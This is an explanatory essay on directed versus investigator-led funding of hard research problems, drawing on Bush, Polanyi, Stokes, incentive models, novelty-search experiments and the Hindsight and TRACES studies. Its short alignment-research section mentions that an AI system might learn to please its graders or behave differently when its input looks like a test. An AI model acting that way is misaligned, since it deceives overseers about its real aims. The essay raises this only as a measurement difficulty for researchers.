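# Mission-Oriented and Curiosity-Driven Research on Hard Unsolved Problems

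## What is being compared

In mission-oriented research, also called directed research, a funder or leader sets the goal in advance and judges the work by progress toward it. In curiosity-driven research, also called investigator-led research, the investigators choose their own questions. Governments, charities and companies pay for both. The choice between them matters most for hard problems that nobody yet knows how to solve. For these, a funder has to either name a target and organize people around it, or back able people and wait. Scientists and politicians have argued about that decision since the 1930s.

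### The dispute over planning science

Vannevar Bush, an American electrical engineer who led the Office of Scientific Research and Development during the Second World War, made the best-known case for free inquiry. His office spent nearly half a billion dollars through some 2,300 contracts and coordinated work that led to radar in combat, mass-produced penicillin and the atomic bomb (Blevins 2020, *NSF and postwar US science*). As the war ended, Bush (1945), in *Science the Endless Frontier*, asked the government to keep paying for research and to loosen its controls. He wrote that progress on a broad front comes from "the free play of free intellects" working on subjects they chose. He described basic research as work done "without thought of practical ends" and called its results scientific capital, a fund of general knowledge on which practical work later draws. Bush argued that although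 nobody can predict what a single study will yield, some fraction of a large number will turn out to be highly useful, often in a distant field. He expected advances against heart disease and cancer to come from discoveries in subjects unrelated to either.

J. D. Bernal, a British crystallographer and Marxist, had already argued for the opposite course. In *The Social Function of Science*, an essay he expanded into a book the next year, Bernal (1938) wrote that the techniques for ending hunger, war and most disease already existed, and that these evils persisted because of outdated political and economic systems. He thought other evils that still looked incurable would yield to a serious, well-funded scientific effort to find their causes. A reviewer in The Spectator (1949) later summarized his position as the view that modern research is free and efficient only if it is planned democratically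 and, to some degree, centrally.

In the United States the planner was Harley Kilgore, a senator from West Virginia who admitted he knew nothing about science. According to the historian Kevles in *The Crisis of Contemporary Science*, Kilgore wanted federal research planned to serve social purposes such as pollution control, help for small businesses and cheap electricity for the countryside, with part of the money spread across the regions. Bush objected to Kilgore's 1943 bill in a twelve-page letter, and wrote his own report partly to preempt him. Their allies then fought for five years over the agency that became the National Science Foundation. Mazuzan (1994), in *The National Science Foundation*, notes that nobody in those years questioned whether the government should support science, only how. Bush wanted a board of scientists to appoint the agency's director. President Truman vetoed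 a bill with a similar arrangement in 1947 because it put the agency beyond the public's control. Under the 1950 law, the president appoints both the director and the board.

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who had criticized Bernal since 1939, made the most ambitious argument against planning in *The Republic of Science* (1962). He asked readers to imagine a team assembling a giant jigsaw puzzle as fast as possible. If the helpers divided the pieces and worked in separate rooms, they would fail, because few of the pieces in any one room would fit together. Putting one person in charge of every move would limit the team to that person's ability. The helpers do best working in sight of one another, each watching for the next step that someone else's piece has made possible. Polanyi thought that scientists coordinate in the same way by reading one another's published results, and that a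 central authority could only get in the way: "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it."

Polanyi also argued that the uses of scientific discoveries are unpredictable. In January 1945 a BBC panel asked him and Bertrand Russell what technical uses the theory of relativity might have. Neither could think of any, forty years after Einstein had published it. The first atomic bomb exploded a few months later. Polanyi observed that Einstein could hardly have aimed at such a result, because a dozen or more major discoveries still stood between the theory and any application.

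Fehér, in *Science and Liberalism*, pointed out that the jigsaw analogy, if it holds, shows only that outside direction is unnecessary, not that it does harm. To argue that it does harm, Polanyi relied on a different analogy, comparing science to a living organism that interference can damage. Polanyi's argument is also narrower than its most quotable sentence suggests. He allowed that scientists may willingly turn to public tasks in an emergency, and he said he had set aside the large amount of work done in industrial and government laboratories. He was defending the growth of science as a whole, so the jigsaw analogy doesn't settle how a funder should pursue a cure for one particular disease.

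The political scientist Donald Stokes went after another part of the dispute, Bush's assumption that the search for understanding and the search for usefulness pull against each other. Stokes, in *Completing the Bush Model*, replaced the single line running from basic to applied research with a grid built on two yes-or-no questions: does the work seek fundamental understanding, and do considerations of use inspire it? Niels Bohr, groping toward a model of the atom, sought understanding with no use in view. Thomas Edison wanted commercial lighting and would not stop for theory; he noted in passing a current that flowed from a hot filament in a vacuum, and moved on from an effect that might have led him to the electron. Louis Pasteur belongs in the box where both answers are yes. He wanted to know at the deepest level how microbes work, and he wanted it in order to deal with sick silkworms,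 anthrax in sheep, spoiled wine and rabies. On the old line Pasteur would have to stand at both ends at once. (Stokes left the remaining box, where both answers are no, without a name, but insisted that it is not empty.)

Advocates of large public missions often cite Pasteur. The management scholar Nicolai Foss, a critic of such missions, thinks they are misreading Stokes. In *Grand Challenges, Pasteur’s Quadrant, and the Knowledge Problem*, Foss argues that Pasteur's example shows what can motivate a scientist, but not that a ministry or a foundation can pick in advance the practical problems that will lead to discoveries. This seems right, and it moves the question from the researcher's motives to the funder's decisions.

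### Three decisions a funder can make or leave open

A funder can control what people study (problem choice), how they study it (approach choice), and how soon and how strictly someone judges the results (the review horizon). "Directed" and "free" are shorthand for combinations of these three controls, which a funder can set independently.

Suppose a health charity sets up a laboratory of thirty people with a single goal, a measles vaccine that survives a month without refrigeration. The charity has full control over the choice of problem, and the staff may not switch to another question about measles, however interesting. But it lets them decide whether to dry the vaccine into a sugary glass, alter the virus or redesign the vial, and the groups can change methods without asking. It also promises eight years of funding, with one serious review at the end of the fifth year. A visitor could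 accurately call this laboratory mission-oriented even though its scientists could truthfully say that nobody tells them what to do.

If the charity also demanded a measurable gain in shelf life every six months, the group altering the virus would probably give up, because it expects no results for three years. It would join the group drying the vaccine, which can report a few extra days at each review. A short review horizon can therefore take away a freedom of approach that the contract still formally grants. An institution can also restrict the method and leave the choice of problem open. For example, a laboratory built around one expensive electron microscope may let its staff study any molecule, so long as they use the microscope.

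Sorted this way, the old opponents disagreed less than they seemed to. Bush credited the government with getting penicillin to the troops in a fraction of the time the work would otherwise have needed. He stressed that the government, while directing work on the problem, had coordinated and funded it without dictating how any institution did its share. Bernal argued for conscious control, but he wrote of scientists at work that "Not orders, but advice, determine action." On the other side, the Society for Freedom in Science (1953), which Polanyi had helped to start, asked in a pamphlet that university scientists choose their own problems, but accepted that controlled teamwork is essential for some problems. The two sides disagreed mainly over who picks the problem. Bush also firmly believed that the review horizon mattered, because he thought research stops being basic once its supporters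 expect quick results from short-term money.

The Lysenko affair influenced the whole debate but falls outside these levers. Polanyi and his allies had in mind the Soviet Union, where the agronomist Trofim Lysenko won political backing for his attack on genetics and the state suppressed the field for decades. Soviet authorities dictated which answers scientists could reach, which a funder does not do by setting a goal, so the affair is weak evidence about what happens when funders set goals.

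You also can't tell from a funder's name how much it directs research or how much freedom it gives researchers. After World War II, the US Navy's Office of Naval Research existed to serve the Navy, but Mazuzan records that it also paid for a wide range of unclassified basic research with little bearing on naval matters. Stokes cites a reporter who found that the office had supported 80 percent of the papers at a 1948 physics conference. We would learn very little about direction and freedom by classing all this money as "military" and comparing it with "civilian" science.

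### Maturity, measurability and feedback

Which setting works better probably depends on the problem, and three of a problem's features matter most.

Problem maturity is how much of the basic science needed for a solution already exists when a program begins. An electrician today can commit to wiring a house by the end of the month, but nobody could have done it in 1750 at any price, because the physics was unknown. Bush wrote that his own wartime successes in medicine were possible only because peacetime research in many fields had left a large backlog of data to draw on. With such a backlog, a leader can divide the remaining work and set deadlines, but without one, the leader may have no way of knowing which work to assign.

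Measurability is whether people who disagree about methods would still agree that progress has been made. Two running coaches may disagree about every detail of training and still both accept the stopwatch, while two parents who disagree about how to raise a considerate child can each read the same afternoon as proof of success. Foss emphasizes this difference, contrasting the Apollo program, where astronauts either reached the moon or did not, with goals such as reducing inequality, where people contest the objective itself. Directed research is defined by judging work on its progress toward a goal, and poor measurability undermines that judgment because it requires some agreement on what progress looks like. Poor measurability also causes trouble for free research, since colleagues must still decide whose results are worth building on.

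A feedback loop is how someone who tries an idea learns whether it worked, and how long that takes. A cook who tastes the soup can correct the salt within seconds, while a landowner who plants walnut trees for timber may not live to find out whether the soil suited them. How the feedback arrives matters as well as how soon. A cook who never tastes the food and relies on what polite guests tell the waiter gets feedback the same evening, but could keep oversalting for years.

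A problem can have some of these features without others. A trial of a drug for a slow disease can have an excellent measure, the number of patients still alive, but a loop ten years long. A review every two years would then have to judge something other than survival, such as papers published or patients enrolled. Polanyi's jigsaw has nearly the best loop and measure possible, because everyone at the table can see whether a piece fits. Scientists who coordinate by reading one another's results need something close to that, so his case for letting them coordinate themselves is somewhat weaker in a field where people cannot tell whether a piece has fitted.

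### Why a fair comparison is hard

The ideal test would give the same people the same money twice, once under direction and once without it. Because history can't be rerun, researchers have to estimate the counterfactual, which is what would have happened under the other arrangement, and several things bias that estimate.

Selective memory distorts the comparison. People remember the Manhattan Project and Apollo because they succeeded. Foss argues that advocates of missions collect such cases, trace each one back to a public decision and infer that the decision was wise, while overlooking the programs that failed. Nor can anyone observe the discoveries that the same scientists might have made elsewhere. Foss is right, but his own examples have the same problem. He cites quantum mechanics, molecular genetics and information theory as research whose uses nobody foresaw, and these are also successes.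 The foreword to the 2020 reissue of Bush's report likewise mentions the Golden Goose awards, which honor curiosity-driven work that later proved valuable. Because the examples on both sides leave out the failures, they can't be used to compare how often each kind of research succeeds.

Timing can also distort the comparison, because governments often launch a directed program when a solution already looks near. Penicillin was a known drug before the American wartime effort began. Bush distinguished between the basic studies that usually produce new treatments and the government coordination that then gets them to patients sooner. Comparing the speed of the wartime effort with that of the earlier research would credit management for progress that came from starting with a known drug. Free researchers also select their problems. According to Polanyi, a good scientist picks one that is neither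 too easy nor too hard for him, which is sensible for the scientist but may leave few people working on the hardest problems. When each side chooses its own problems, differences in their results partly reflect differences in the problems.

The benefits of free research also tend to come late and in a different field. An audit in 1944 would have found no technical uses of relativity. Any study has to stop counting benefits at some date, and an early date favors directed work. Judging projects by their goals has the opposite bias. A project with no stated goal can't miss it, and every later benefit counts in its favor, while a directed program that misses its target looks like a failure even if it produced a valuable spillover, meaning a benefit outside its stated goal. Some cases could also be classified either way. Stokes describes how Irving Langmuir became fascinated by the surfaces of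 electronic components made by General Electric and won a Nobel Prize for working out their physics, work that also laid the basis for patents that protected the company's market for years.

Comparisons also have to account for who gets the funding. Funders who offer freedom usually offer it to scientists with outstanding records, as Bush wanted, and such scientists would probably do well under most arrangements. Economists studying the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which gives biologists long and flexible support, therefore compared its investigators with similarly accomplished scientists on ordinary grants. Few other comparisons in this area have come as close to holding talent constant.

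### Alignment research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than people. Success is hard to recognize, partly because good behavior in tests has more than one possible explanation. The system may have the aims its developers wanted, or training may have taught it to produce whatever its graders reward, or to act differently when its input resembles a test. The scores could look the same in every case. Researchers often rely on proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks that stand in for a goal they cannot test directly, and then disagree about how much weight to give success on them. The systems that worry researchers most may not exist yet, so a method can pass every available trial and still fail on the first system for which it matters. As a result, the most important feedback loop is incomplete,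 and researchers dispute how well progress can be measured. They also dispute how mature the field is. Some think that refining current techniques will be enough, and others think that the basic science is still missing.

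## Models of directed and free research, and experiments that test them

Economists can use a model to compare the same scientist working on the same problem with and without a director. This comparison is impossible in real history, but the result depends on the assumptions the economists choose.

### When direction starts to pay

Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, modeled research as a series of stages leading to a valuable product, with failure at any stage ending the project. At each stage a scientist can follow a practical strategy, which may carry the idea forward, or an alternative strategy, which can't. Nobody knows in advance which the scientist will enjoy more, because that depends on details that only appear after a close look at the idea. A university lets the scientist decide, while a firm insists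 on the practical strategy and has to pay higher wages because scientists dislike giving up the choice. This freedom covers the choice of both problem and approach.

Let *p* be the chance that the practical strategy succeeds, *α* the chance that a free scientist prefers it, *V* the value of success, and *z* the payment that compensates a scientist for doing the less attractive work. A firm overrules the scientist's preference with probability 1 − *α*, so direction adds (1 − *α*)*z* to the wage. It also adds (1 − *α*)*pV* to the expected return, because the scientist pursues the practical strategy even when a free one would not. The factor 1 − *α* cancels, so direction is profitable exactly when *pV* is greater than *z*.

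At earlier stages, *V* is the value of reaching the next stage. That value is lower further from the product, because more can still go wrong and more wages remain to be paid, while *z* stays the same. Direction therefore becomes worthwhile at some stage and remains so through the last. Aghion and colleagues proved that this order, with free research first and directed research after it, holds even when the chance of success varies arbitrarily from stage to stage.

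Suppose a line of research has three stages, each with a 0.5 chance of success, and leads to a product worth 20. A free scientist works on the right task with probability 0.6. A directed scientist costs 1.3 per stage and a free one costs 0.3. The calculation starts at the last stage and works backward. At stage 3, direction returns 0.5 × 20 − 1.3 = 8.7 on average, and freedom returns 0.6 × 0.5 × 20 − 0.3 = 5.7. Direction returns more, so completing stage 2 is worth 8.7, and this value replaces 20 in the calculation for stage 2.

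| Stage | Prize for passing it | Directed | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 8.7 | 5.7 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 3.05 | 2.31 |
| 1 | 3.05 | 0.225 | 0.615 |

In this version of the model, free research is the better choice at stage 1 only because it costs less. A free scientist has a 30 percent chance of passing that stage and a directed one has 50 percent, so starting with free research cuts the chance of reaching the product from 12.5 to 7.5 percent. This differs from Polanyi's case for free inquiry, which he defended because he thought it discovered more.

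Letting the employer decide how many scientists to hire brings the model somewhat closer to Polanyi's view. Aghion and colleagues give an example of an eight-stage research line in which each scientist on the right task has a 10 percent chance of success. With three free stages followed by five directed ones, the line succeeds 7.8 percent of the time. If a firm takes over at stage 2, the figure drops to 4.4 percent, because the firm finds it too expensive to hire more than about two scientists at that stage. The example exaggerates the effect by setting the free scientists' wage at zero, but it is believable that firms make fewer attempts when researchers are expensive.

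The result also depends on the value of the product. If the product in the three-stage example were worth 28 instead of 20, directed research would be the better choice at every stage, though only barely at the first. On this reasoning, a funder who values a goal highly enough should direct the work from the beginning.

The gap in wages matters even more. In the example, directed scientists are more than four times as expensive as free ones. The best evidence Aghion and colleagues had was Stern's study of new biology PhDs who held several job offers at once, which estimated the difference at roughly 20 to 30 percent of salary. If free scientists cost 1 and directed ones 1.3, directed research is more profitable at all three stages, and a free first stage loses money. In general, free research can be the better choice at a stage worth funding only if *αz* exceeds the free wage. With a premium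 of 20 to 30 percent, free scientists would have to choose the right task at least 77 to 83 percent of the time. Aghion and colleagues reply that job offers reveal the preferences only of people willing to consider both kinds of job, and that some scientists wouldn't work for a firm at any salary. They add that firms also have to pay supervisors. Both points are fair, but Aghion and colleagues don't quantify either.

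Their stronger reply drops the assumption that wandering is worthless. Suppose the alternative strategy sometimes produces an idea that opens new lines of research, which a firm ignores because they are so far from any product that pursuing them at its wages would lose money. Direction is then better only when *pV* exceeds *z* plus the expected value of the new lines. In the three-stage example, *z* is 2.5 and *pV* at stage 2 is 4.35, so freedom would be better at that stage too if the expected value of the new lines were more than 1.85. This is Bush's argument about unforeseen uses in algebraic form, and it has the same weakness, since nobody can measure the value of those lines in advance.

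The paper cites a study by Kaplan, Sensoy and Stromberg as evidence that firms develop ideas narrowly. Of the 49 venture-backed companies in the study, only one changed its main line of business. Aghion and colleagues concede that this hardly tests the theory. The study followed companies that had gone public, and a company whose first plan worked has little reason to abandon it.

The model assumes that all free scientists at a given stage prefer the same strategy. Free research is risky in the model because a whole field can be attracted to the same wrong choice at once. If a hundred scientists had independent tastes instead, about sixty would always choose the right task, and a funder would only have to compare wage bills.

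### A director who may be wrong

The firm in this model always knows which strategy is the practical one, and for a hard unsolved problem that is probably the model's least realistic assumption.

The following extension, which isn't in the paper, relaxes this assumption. The director picks one task, which is right with probability *q*, and insists on it whether or not it is right. Direction is now profitable when (*q* − *α*)*pV* is greater than the difference in wages. If *q* is no higher than *α*, the left side is zero or negative while the right side is positive. A director who chooses no better than the scientists therefore never earns back the extra wages, at any stage or for any prize. If the director does choose better, a larger prize increases the gain from direction.

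In the three-stage example, the wage difference is 1. For direction to be the better choice, the director would have to be right more than 70 percent of the time at stage 3 and more than 83 percent of the time at stage 2, where the prize is 8.7. At stage 1, even a perfect director isn't worth the extra wage. The values of *q* and *α* presumably depend on how mature the problem is. A well-informed manager can see which tasks remain once the basic science exists, but may only be guessing before then, as everyone else is.

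Even when nobody knows which task is right, a director can still help by dividing a team between the two tasks instead of backing a favorite. Two free scientists who share a preference are both on the right task 60 percent of the time, and then have a 75 percent chance that at least one succeeds, which gives 45 percent overall. If a director puts one scientist on each task, somebody is always on the right one, and the chance of success is 50 percent. At the wages in the example, the extra five percentage points are worth the cost only if the prize is above 40.

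In the model by Aghion and colleagues, a manager spends resources to become informed and leaves the scientist alone if that fails. Managers gather more information as the product gets closer, so firms become more controlling in the later stages. Aghion and colleagues mention 3M and Google, which let some employees spend a day a week on their own interests. A real program manager who doesn't know which task is right may still have milestones to enforce, and the extension describes that manager better than this model does.

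Even a firm with a gentle manager can't credibly promise to leave its researchers alone, because it sets the wage first and decides afterward how closely to supervise them. Aghion and colleagues suggest that universities can make that promise, because a dean who gets no share of the profits has little reason to interfere.

### Paying people to try something new

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) studies a similar promise about when an employer will judge the work. In each of two periods, a worker can use an old method with a known success rate, try a new method that is probably worse but might be much better, or do nothing.

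*Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013) builds a game on this model in which players prospect for gold twice. Mountain 1 yields 100 nuggets half the time. Mountain 2 yields 100 nuggets on every visit if it is rich and nothing if it is barren, and in one version it has a 35 percent chance of being rich. A player who stays with Mountain 1 can expect 100 nuggets in total. A player who tries Mountain 2 first, and switches to Mountain 1 if it is barren, can expect 102.5. The expected yield is only 35 nuggets in the first period but rises to 67.5 in the second, because the player then knows whether Mountain 2 is rich.

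If the player keeps a tenth of the gold, exploring raises their expected share by a quarter of a nugget, which is less than the extra cost of Mountain 2. The player will stick with Mountain 1 even though the employer would prefer that they try Mountain 2. If the player instead keeps a tenth of the second period's gold and nothing from the first, exploring becomes the better choice. Thirty people played under both schemes. Nine started with Mountain 2 under ordinary performance pay, compared with 24 when only the second period counted.

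Delayed pay did worse when Mountain 2 had only a 5 percent chance of being rich. The employer's expected profit was then about 76 under ordinary performance pay and 59 under delayed pay. More than half the players on delayed pay sat out the first period, because they had nothing to gain from working and Mountain 2 wasn't worth exploring.

In Manso's general result, the cheapest contract for encouraging exploration pays nothing for early success, because early success is more likely with the old method and a bonus would push people back toward it. Someone who fails and then succeeds earns more than someone who succeeds and then fails. If a new method is very likely to fail at first, the contract may pay a bonus for early failure, since failing is then the best evidence that the worker tried the new method. The employer also has to commit to the whole contract in advance. A series of one-period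 contracts costs more, and in some cases can't produce exploration at all, because a bonus for early success encourages workers to use the old method and a bonus for early failure encourages them to do nothing.

Manso also found that timely feedback is essential for exploration, because people need to know that something has failed before they will know to switch. Under his theory, the best arrangement is therefore a long review horizon with quick feedback. The theory does not support the idea that scientists do best when nobody ever judges their results, and the main experiment by Ederer and Manso bears this out.

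In that experiment, people ran a computerized lemonade stand for 20 rounds, choosing its location, recipe, color and price. In a letter, the previous manager described a decent strategy for the business district and admitted to never having tried selling anywhere else. The best strategy was to sell at the school, with a very different recipe. Moving there with the old recipe would have looked like a mistake. Ederer and Manso randomly assigned 144 players to one of three kinds of pay: a fixed wage, half the profits from all 20 rounds, or half the profits from only the last ten.

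By the final round, about 80 percent of the players on delayed pay were selling at the school, compared with 60 percent on the fixed wage and 40 percent on ordinary performance pay. In the first ten rounds, the delayed-pay group chose a new location 82 percent of the time, while the performance-pay group did so 51 percent of the time. The delayed-pay group also earned the highest average profit over the whole game, 111 francs a round, compared with 96 for performance pay and 102 for the fixed wage.

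The fixed-wage players had complete freedom and no penalty for failure, and they did explore. But they spent less time on each decision, and only 55 percent kept careful records of what they had tried, compared with 82 percent of players on delayed pay. Poor records are a handicap on a hard problem, because researchers learn very little from a failed attempt that nobody wrote down.

Players in two further groups also had delayed pay, but their game would end after round ten if their profits by then were below 800 francs. They could reach that sum without leaving the business district. In one group, only 45 percent of the players who continued past round ten ended up at the school. In the other, players who lost the stand received 250 francs, which raised the figure to 65 percent. The difference was no longer statistically significant when Ederer and Manso compared all players at round ten,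 including those who failed. The threat itself clearly reduced the share of players at the school in both comparisons. Like the six-month review of the vaccine laboratory, it reduced a freedom that the rules still allowed.

The players received reliable profit reports after every round, and the designers had made sure there was a better option to find. The Howard Hughes comparison examined the same idea in real laboratories.

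### Rewards for what can be counted

Delayed reward requires an employer who can recognize success when it finally comes. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked what happens when part of the work leaves no reliable measure. Their leading example is teaching. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they may teach the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing. (In 1989 a geography teacher in South Carolina got caught giving students the answers to a statewide test in order to improve her own rating.)

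In the simplest form of the model, a worker has two tasks that draw on the same pool of effort, and the employer can measure only one of them. The worker will do a certain amount of work without a bonus, and up to that point doesn't mind how the employer divides it between the tasks. If the employer pays a bonus for the measured task, only hours spent on that task earn money, so the worker puts in more hours in total and spends all of them on it.

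Suppose a researcher willingly works 40 hours a week, and the value of the work is the hours spent on experiments multiplied by the hours spent checking whether the experiments mean anything. With fixed pay and an even split, the value is 20 × 20 = 400. A bonus for completed experiments might raise the week to 50 hours, all spent on experiments, and the value would fall to 50 × 0 = 0. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that when the unmeasured task is essential in this sense, the best contract contains no bonus, even if the worker doesn't mind risk.

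This is a mechanism behind Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it was meant to measure once it becomes a target. It is a particular danger for research that relies on proxy tasks. But the extreme result depends on very strong assumptions. If doing one task makes the other easier, as when careful experiments make checking quicker, rewarding the measured task helps both. Real scientists also care about how they divide their time, and many would keep checking their results without a reward.

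Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that, instead of removing the bonus altogether, an employer should group the easily measured tasks into one job and the hard-to-measure tasks into another, then pay strong incentives only in the first. A research program could, for example, pay one team by results for building instruments and give a separate team steady salaries to work out what the readings mean. If one person had to do both kinds of task, a single contract would still have to cover both.

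### Deceptive objectives

The measure in the teaching example is incomplete, but even an accurate measure that is easy to take and directly about the goal can lead the wrong way. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call an objective deceptive when a reasonable search that follows it is unlikely to reach the goal in a reasonable time. In their example of a woven finger trap, pulling your fingers apart seems the obvious way to get free but tightens the trap, so you have to push them together first. A score based on the distance between your fingers would fall when you made this correct first move.

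They tested this with simulated robots in a maze, each controlled by a small neural network. A program scored the controllers, copied the best ones with random changes and repeated the cycle. In the goal-directed runs, a robot's score depended on how close it ended up to the exit. In the other runs, the program ignored the exit and rewarded novelty, measured as the average distance between where a robot stopped and the nearest places where other robots, past or current, had stopped. The two methods were otherwise the same.

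In the easier maze both methods succeeded in all 40 runs, but novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average and goal-directed search about 56,000. The harder maze had dead ends close to the exit, and a robot had to move well away from the exit before reaching it. Novelty search solved that maze in 39 of 40 runs. Goal-directed search solved it in three and random selection in four, so the distance score gave no advantage.

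Lehman and Stanley built that maze to be deceptive, so the margin is weak evidence of how often real problems are deceptive. They also tested both methods on a standard problem in the field, teaching a two-legged robot to walk, where early attempts at a stride mostly end in a fall. Over 50 runs, the robots from novelty search walked 4.0 meters on average, and those from goal-directed search walked 2.9. The best novelty robot covered 13.7 meters, about twice the best distance from the other method. Novelty search's advantage was solid, but far smaller than in the maze.

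Novelty search also failed badly when Lehman and Stanley removed two of the hard maze's walls, which let robots wander into empty space and always stop somewhere new. It succeeded in five of 100 runs, while goal-directed search succeeded in two, a difference too small to mean anything. Researchers in a field without constraints can likewise keep producing new work without learning anything about the question that matters.

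The results of novelty search also depend on how novelty is defined. Lehman and Stanley chose to compare robots by where they stopped, because location is what counts in a maze. When they counted two robots as different only if they stopped at different distances from the exit, novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. They had therefore guided the search by using their knowledge of the task to decide which differences counted. Novelty search needs no measure of progress, but the program still had to check whether each robot had reached the exit in order to recognize a solution when one appeared.

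The results count against rewarding each step by how close it seems to the goal, but not against having a goal. A designer with a map of the maze could reward robots for reaching the right turnings in order. Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that carefully graded tasks of this kind can work, but designing them requires close knowledge of the problem, and for ambitious goals it may be impossible to work out the intermediate steps beforehand. This is the director's *q* in another form. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* claims more generally that the more ambitious the objective, the less information a score based on it provides. That is plausible for immature problems, where nobody can say what the intermediate steps look like, but less so for mature ones such as wiring a house, where each finished circuit brings the end closer.

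Lehman and Stanley also suggest searching for novelty first, then using an objective to refine the most promising results. Aghion and colleagues' model likewise puts free research early and directed research late, but that result comes from comparing wages rather than from robot experiments.

### When an ambitious target helps

Carnehl and Schneider (2025), in *A Quest for Knowledge*, give a reason to steer researchers toward distant questions. In their model, answering one question also tells people something about others, and more about those closest to it. A question right next to existing knowledge is easy but its answer adds little, while a very distant one is difficult and its answer connects to little that people already know. The immediate benefit is therefore greatest at some middle distance.

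They call a question beyond that distance a moonshot. Answering one has less immediate benefit, but it can still improve the growth of knowledge, because later researchers can work in the gap between the new answer and the old ones, guided by a known result on each side. This works only if someone answers the question and the target is not so far away that the answer is of little help in studying the gap.

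A moonshot largely benefits the people who come afterward, so a scientist who gains only from the immediate value of a discovery has too little reason to attempt one. This gives a funder a case for choosing the problem without claiming to know the best method. It also partly challenges Polanyi's jigsaw analogy, in which each helper looks for the next piece that fits, because helpers who only do that may never start a new patch away from the pieces already joined.

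### Problems that take decades

These experiments use hour-long tasks or thousands of quick, inexpensive computer trials. Novelty search needed about 35,000 trials on average to solve the hard maze. Researchers in a field where each attempt takes three years can't search that way, and would have to rely much more on judgment about which attempts to make.

Manso's contract faces a different difficulty on long problems, because it requires both the scientist who puts up with early failure and the employer who promised the late reward to still be there when the reward is due. On a problem that takes forty years, the scientist may have retired and the funder may have new leaders with other plans. The funder can still tolerate failure, but without the late reward the contract resembles the lemonade players' fixed wage. A funder could substitute intermediate rewards, such as promotion or renewed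 grants, but somebody would then have to judge partial progress, which brings back the problems of deceptive objectives and unmeasured tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom thought their model best suited to pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year.

The staged model also has trouble with long problems because it assumes the planner knows how many stages remain, how likely each is to succeed and what the product is worth. Nobody working on an unsolved problem knows these things. A funder who believes two stages remain when there are eight will start directing the research too early, and nothing in the model would reveal the error until the money ran out.

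None of these studies tests Polanyi's central claim, that free scientists coordinate well by reading one another's results. The lemonade players worked alone, and the simulated robots never met. In the staged model, university scientists publish their findings and some may open new lines of research, but everyone at a given stage prefers the same strategy, so they cannot divide the work among themselves.

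## Tracing inventions back to the research behind them

Bush's argument about unforeseen uses depends on how much practical work owes to research that had no practical aim, a quantity the models could only represent with a symbol. Since the 1960s, several groups have tried to measure it by working backward. They choose something useful, such as a missile or a heart operation, list the earlier research it depended on, and classify each item as directed or undirected. The list seems to support Bush if most of the items are undirected, and the planners if most are directed. Two American government agencies tried this within a few years of each other and got opposite answers.

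### Project Hindsight

In 1965 the US Defense Department set out to learn what it was getting for the more than a billion dollars a year it was spending on research. *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) reports that teams of government scientists and engineers examined 20 weapons and other pieces of equipment, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a howitzer and a night-vision scope. Each team looked for science or technology that the system's predecessor had lacked. It asked the engineers who had used the new knowledge where they had found it, then asked the people they named the same question, and so on until it reached the originator. The teams recorded each step as an "event", meaning a new idea and the work that first tested it, and documented 710 events in all.

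The teams also asked why people had done the work. Under the project's definitions, directed research begins with a stated problem and ends with a report to whoever posed it. Undirected research begins with an observation of some phenomenon and ends with a report to other scientists. Sherwin and Isenson, the two officials who ran the project, reported in 1967 that a recognized defense need had motivated nearly 95 percent of the 710 events. Undirected science had produced only 0.3 percent, or about two events. The teams classified 9 percent of the events as science rather than technology, but almost all of that science was directed too.

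"Directed" here refers mainly to the choice of problem. In more than 85 percent of the technological events, a group working on an application had already defined the problem, but the people doing the research supplied the technical initiative about 70 percent of the time. Isenson singled out programs that combined specific goals with freedom to try several approaches. One of these, the Air Force's Navaho missile, never became an operational weapon, but it was among the richest sources of technology for other systems. No existing engine or guidance system could meet Navaho's requirements, so the Air Force set generous technical objectives and paid for work on several designs.

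Some of the useful scientific ideas came from people whose peers thought they were on the wrong track, and who had to leave and find new funding. At least four of those ideas grew into dominant technologies. Isenson concluded that every field needs more than one funder. The study, which planners liked to cite, thus offers a point in favor of letting researchers choose their own approaches.

### Why a second study found the opposite

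The National Science Foundation, which paid for much of the country's undirected research, had reason to worry about these results. It commissioned *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES). Volume 1* (1968) from the IIT Research Institute in Chicago. The researchers traced five innovations: magnetic ferrites (materials used in computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation (a technique for trapping unstable molecules in a frozen gas). They sorted the events behind each one into nonmission research, mission-oriented research, and development and application. About 70 percent of the events were nonmission research.

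Much of the disagreement comes from how far back each team searched. The Hindsight teams traced technology back only to about 1945, though they included some science from as early as 1935. In their own data, directed basic research took about nine years to reach a weapon, while some undirected research took 20 years or more. Since most of the weapons dated from around 1960, much of the undirected work behind them had probably happened before the period the teams covered. The TRACES researchers went back as far as the 1850s and found that nonmission research peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation. The two studies therefore roughly agree about the delay, but only TRACES covered enough earlier years to include the peak.

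The choice of cases widened the difference between the results. Hindsight counted only improvements on an earlier system. The second Minuteman missile, for example, needed about 50 advances that the first had lacked, and Hindsight left out everything the two had in common. The contraceptive pill and the electron microscope had no close predecessors, so all the earlier research behind them counted. Isenson acknowledged that a study of the first atomic bomb would have looked different, because a few very large discoveries by Einstein, Fermi and other physicists seemed to account for most of the bomb's development.

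A made-up case shows how strong these effects can be. Suppose a radio receiver finished in 1962 depended on ten events. Four were undirected and occurred in 1864, 1905, 1927 and 1938. The other six were directed and occurred between 1946 and 1961, three of them after an earlier model went on sale in 1955.

| What the researchers count | Events | Undirected share |
|---|---|---|
| Everything since 1850 | 10 | 40 percent |
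| Everything since 1935 | 7 | 14 percent |
| Everything since 1945 | 6 | 0 percent |
| Everything since 1850 that the 1955 model lacked | 3 | 0 percent |

Nobody has misclassified anything in this table, and the history of the receiver is the same in every row.

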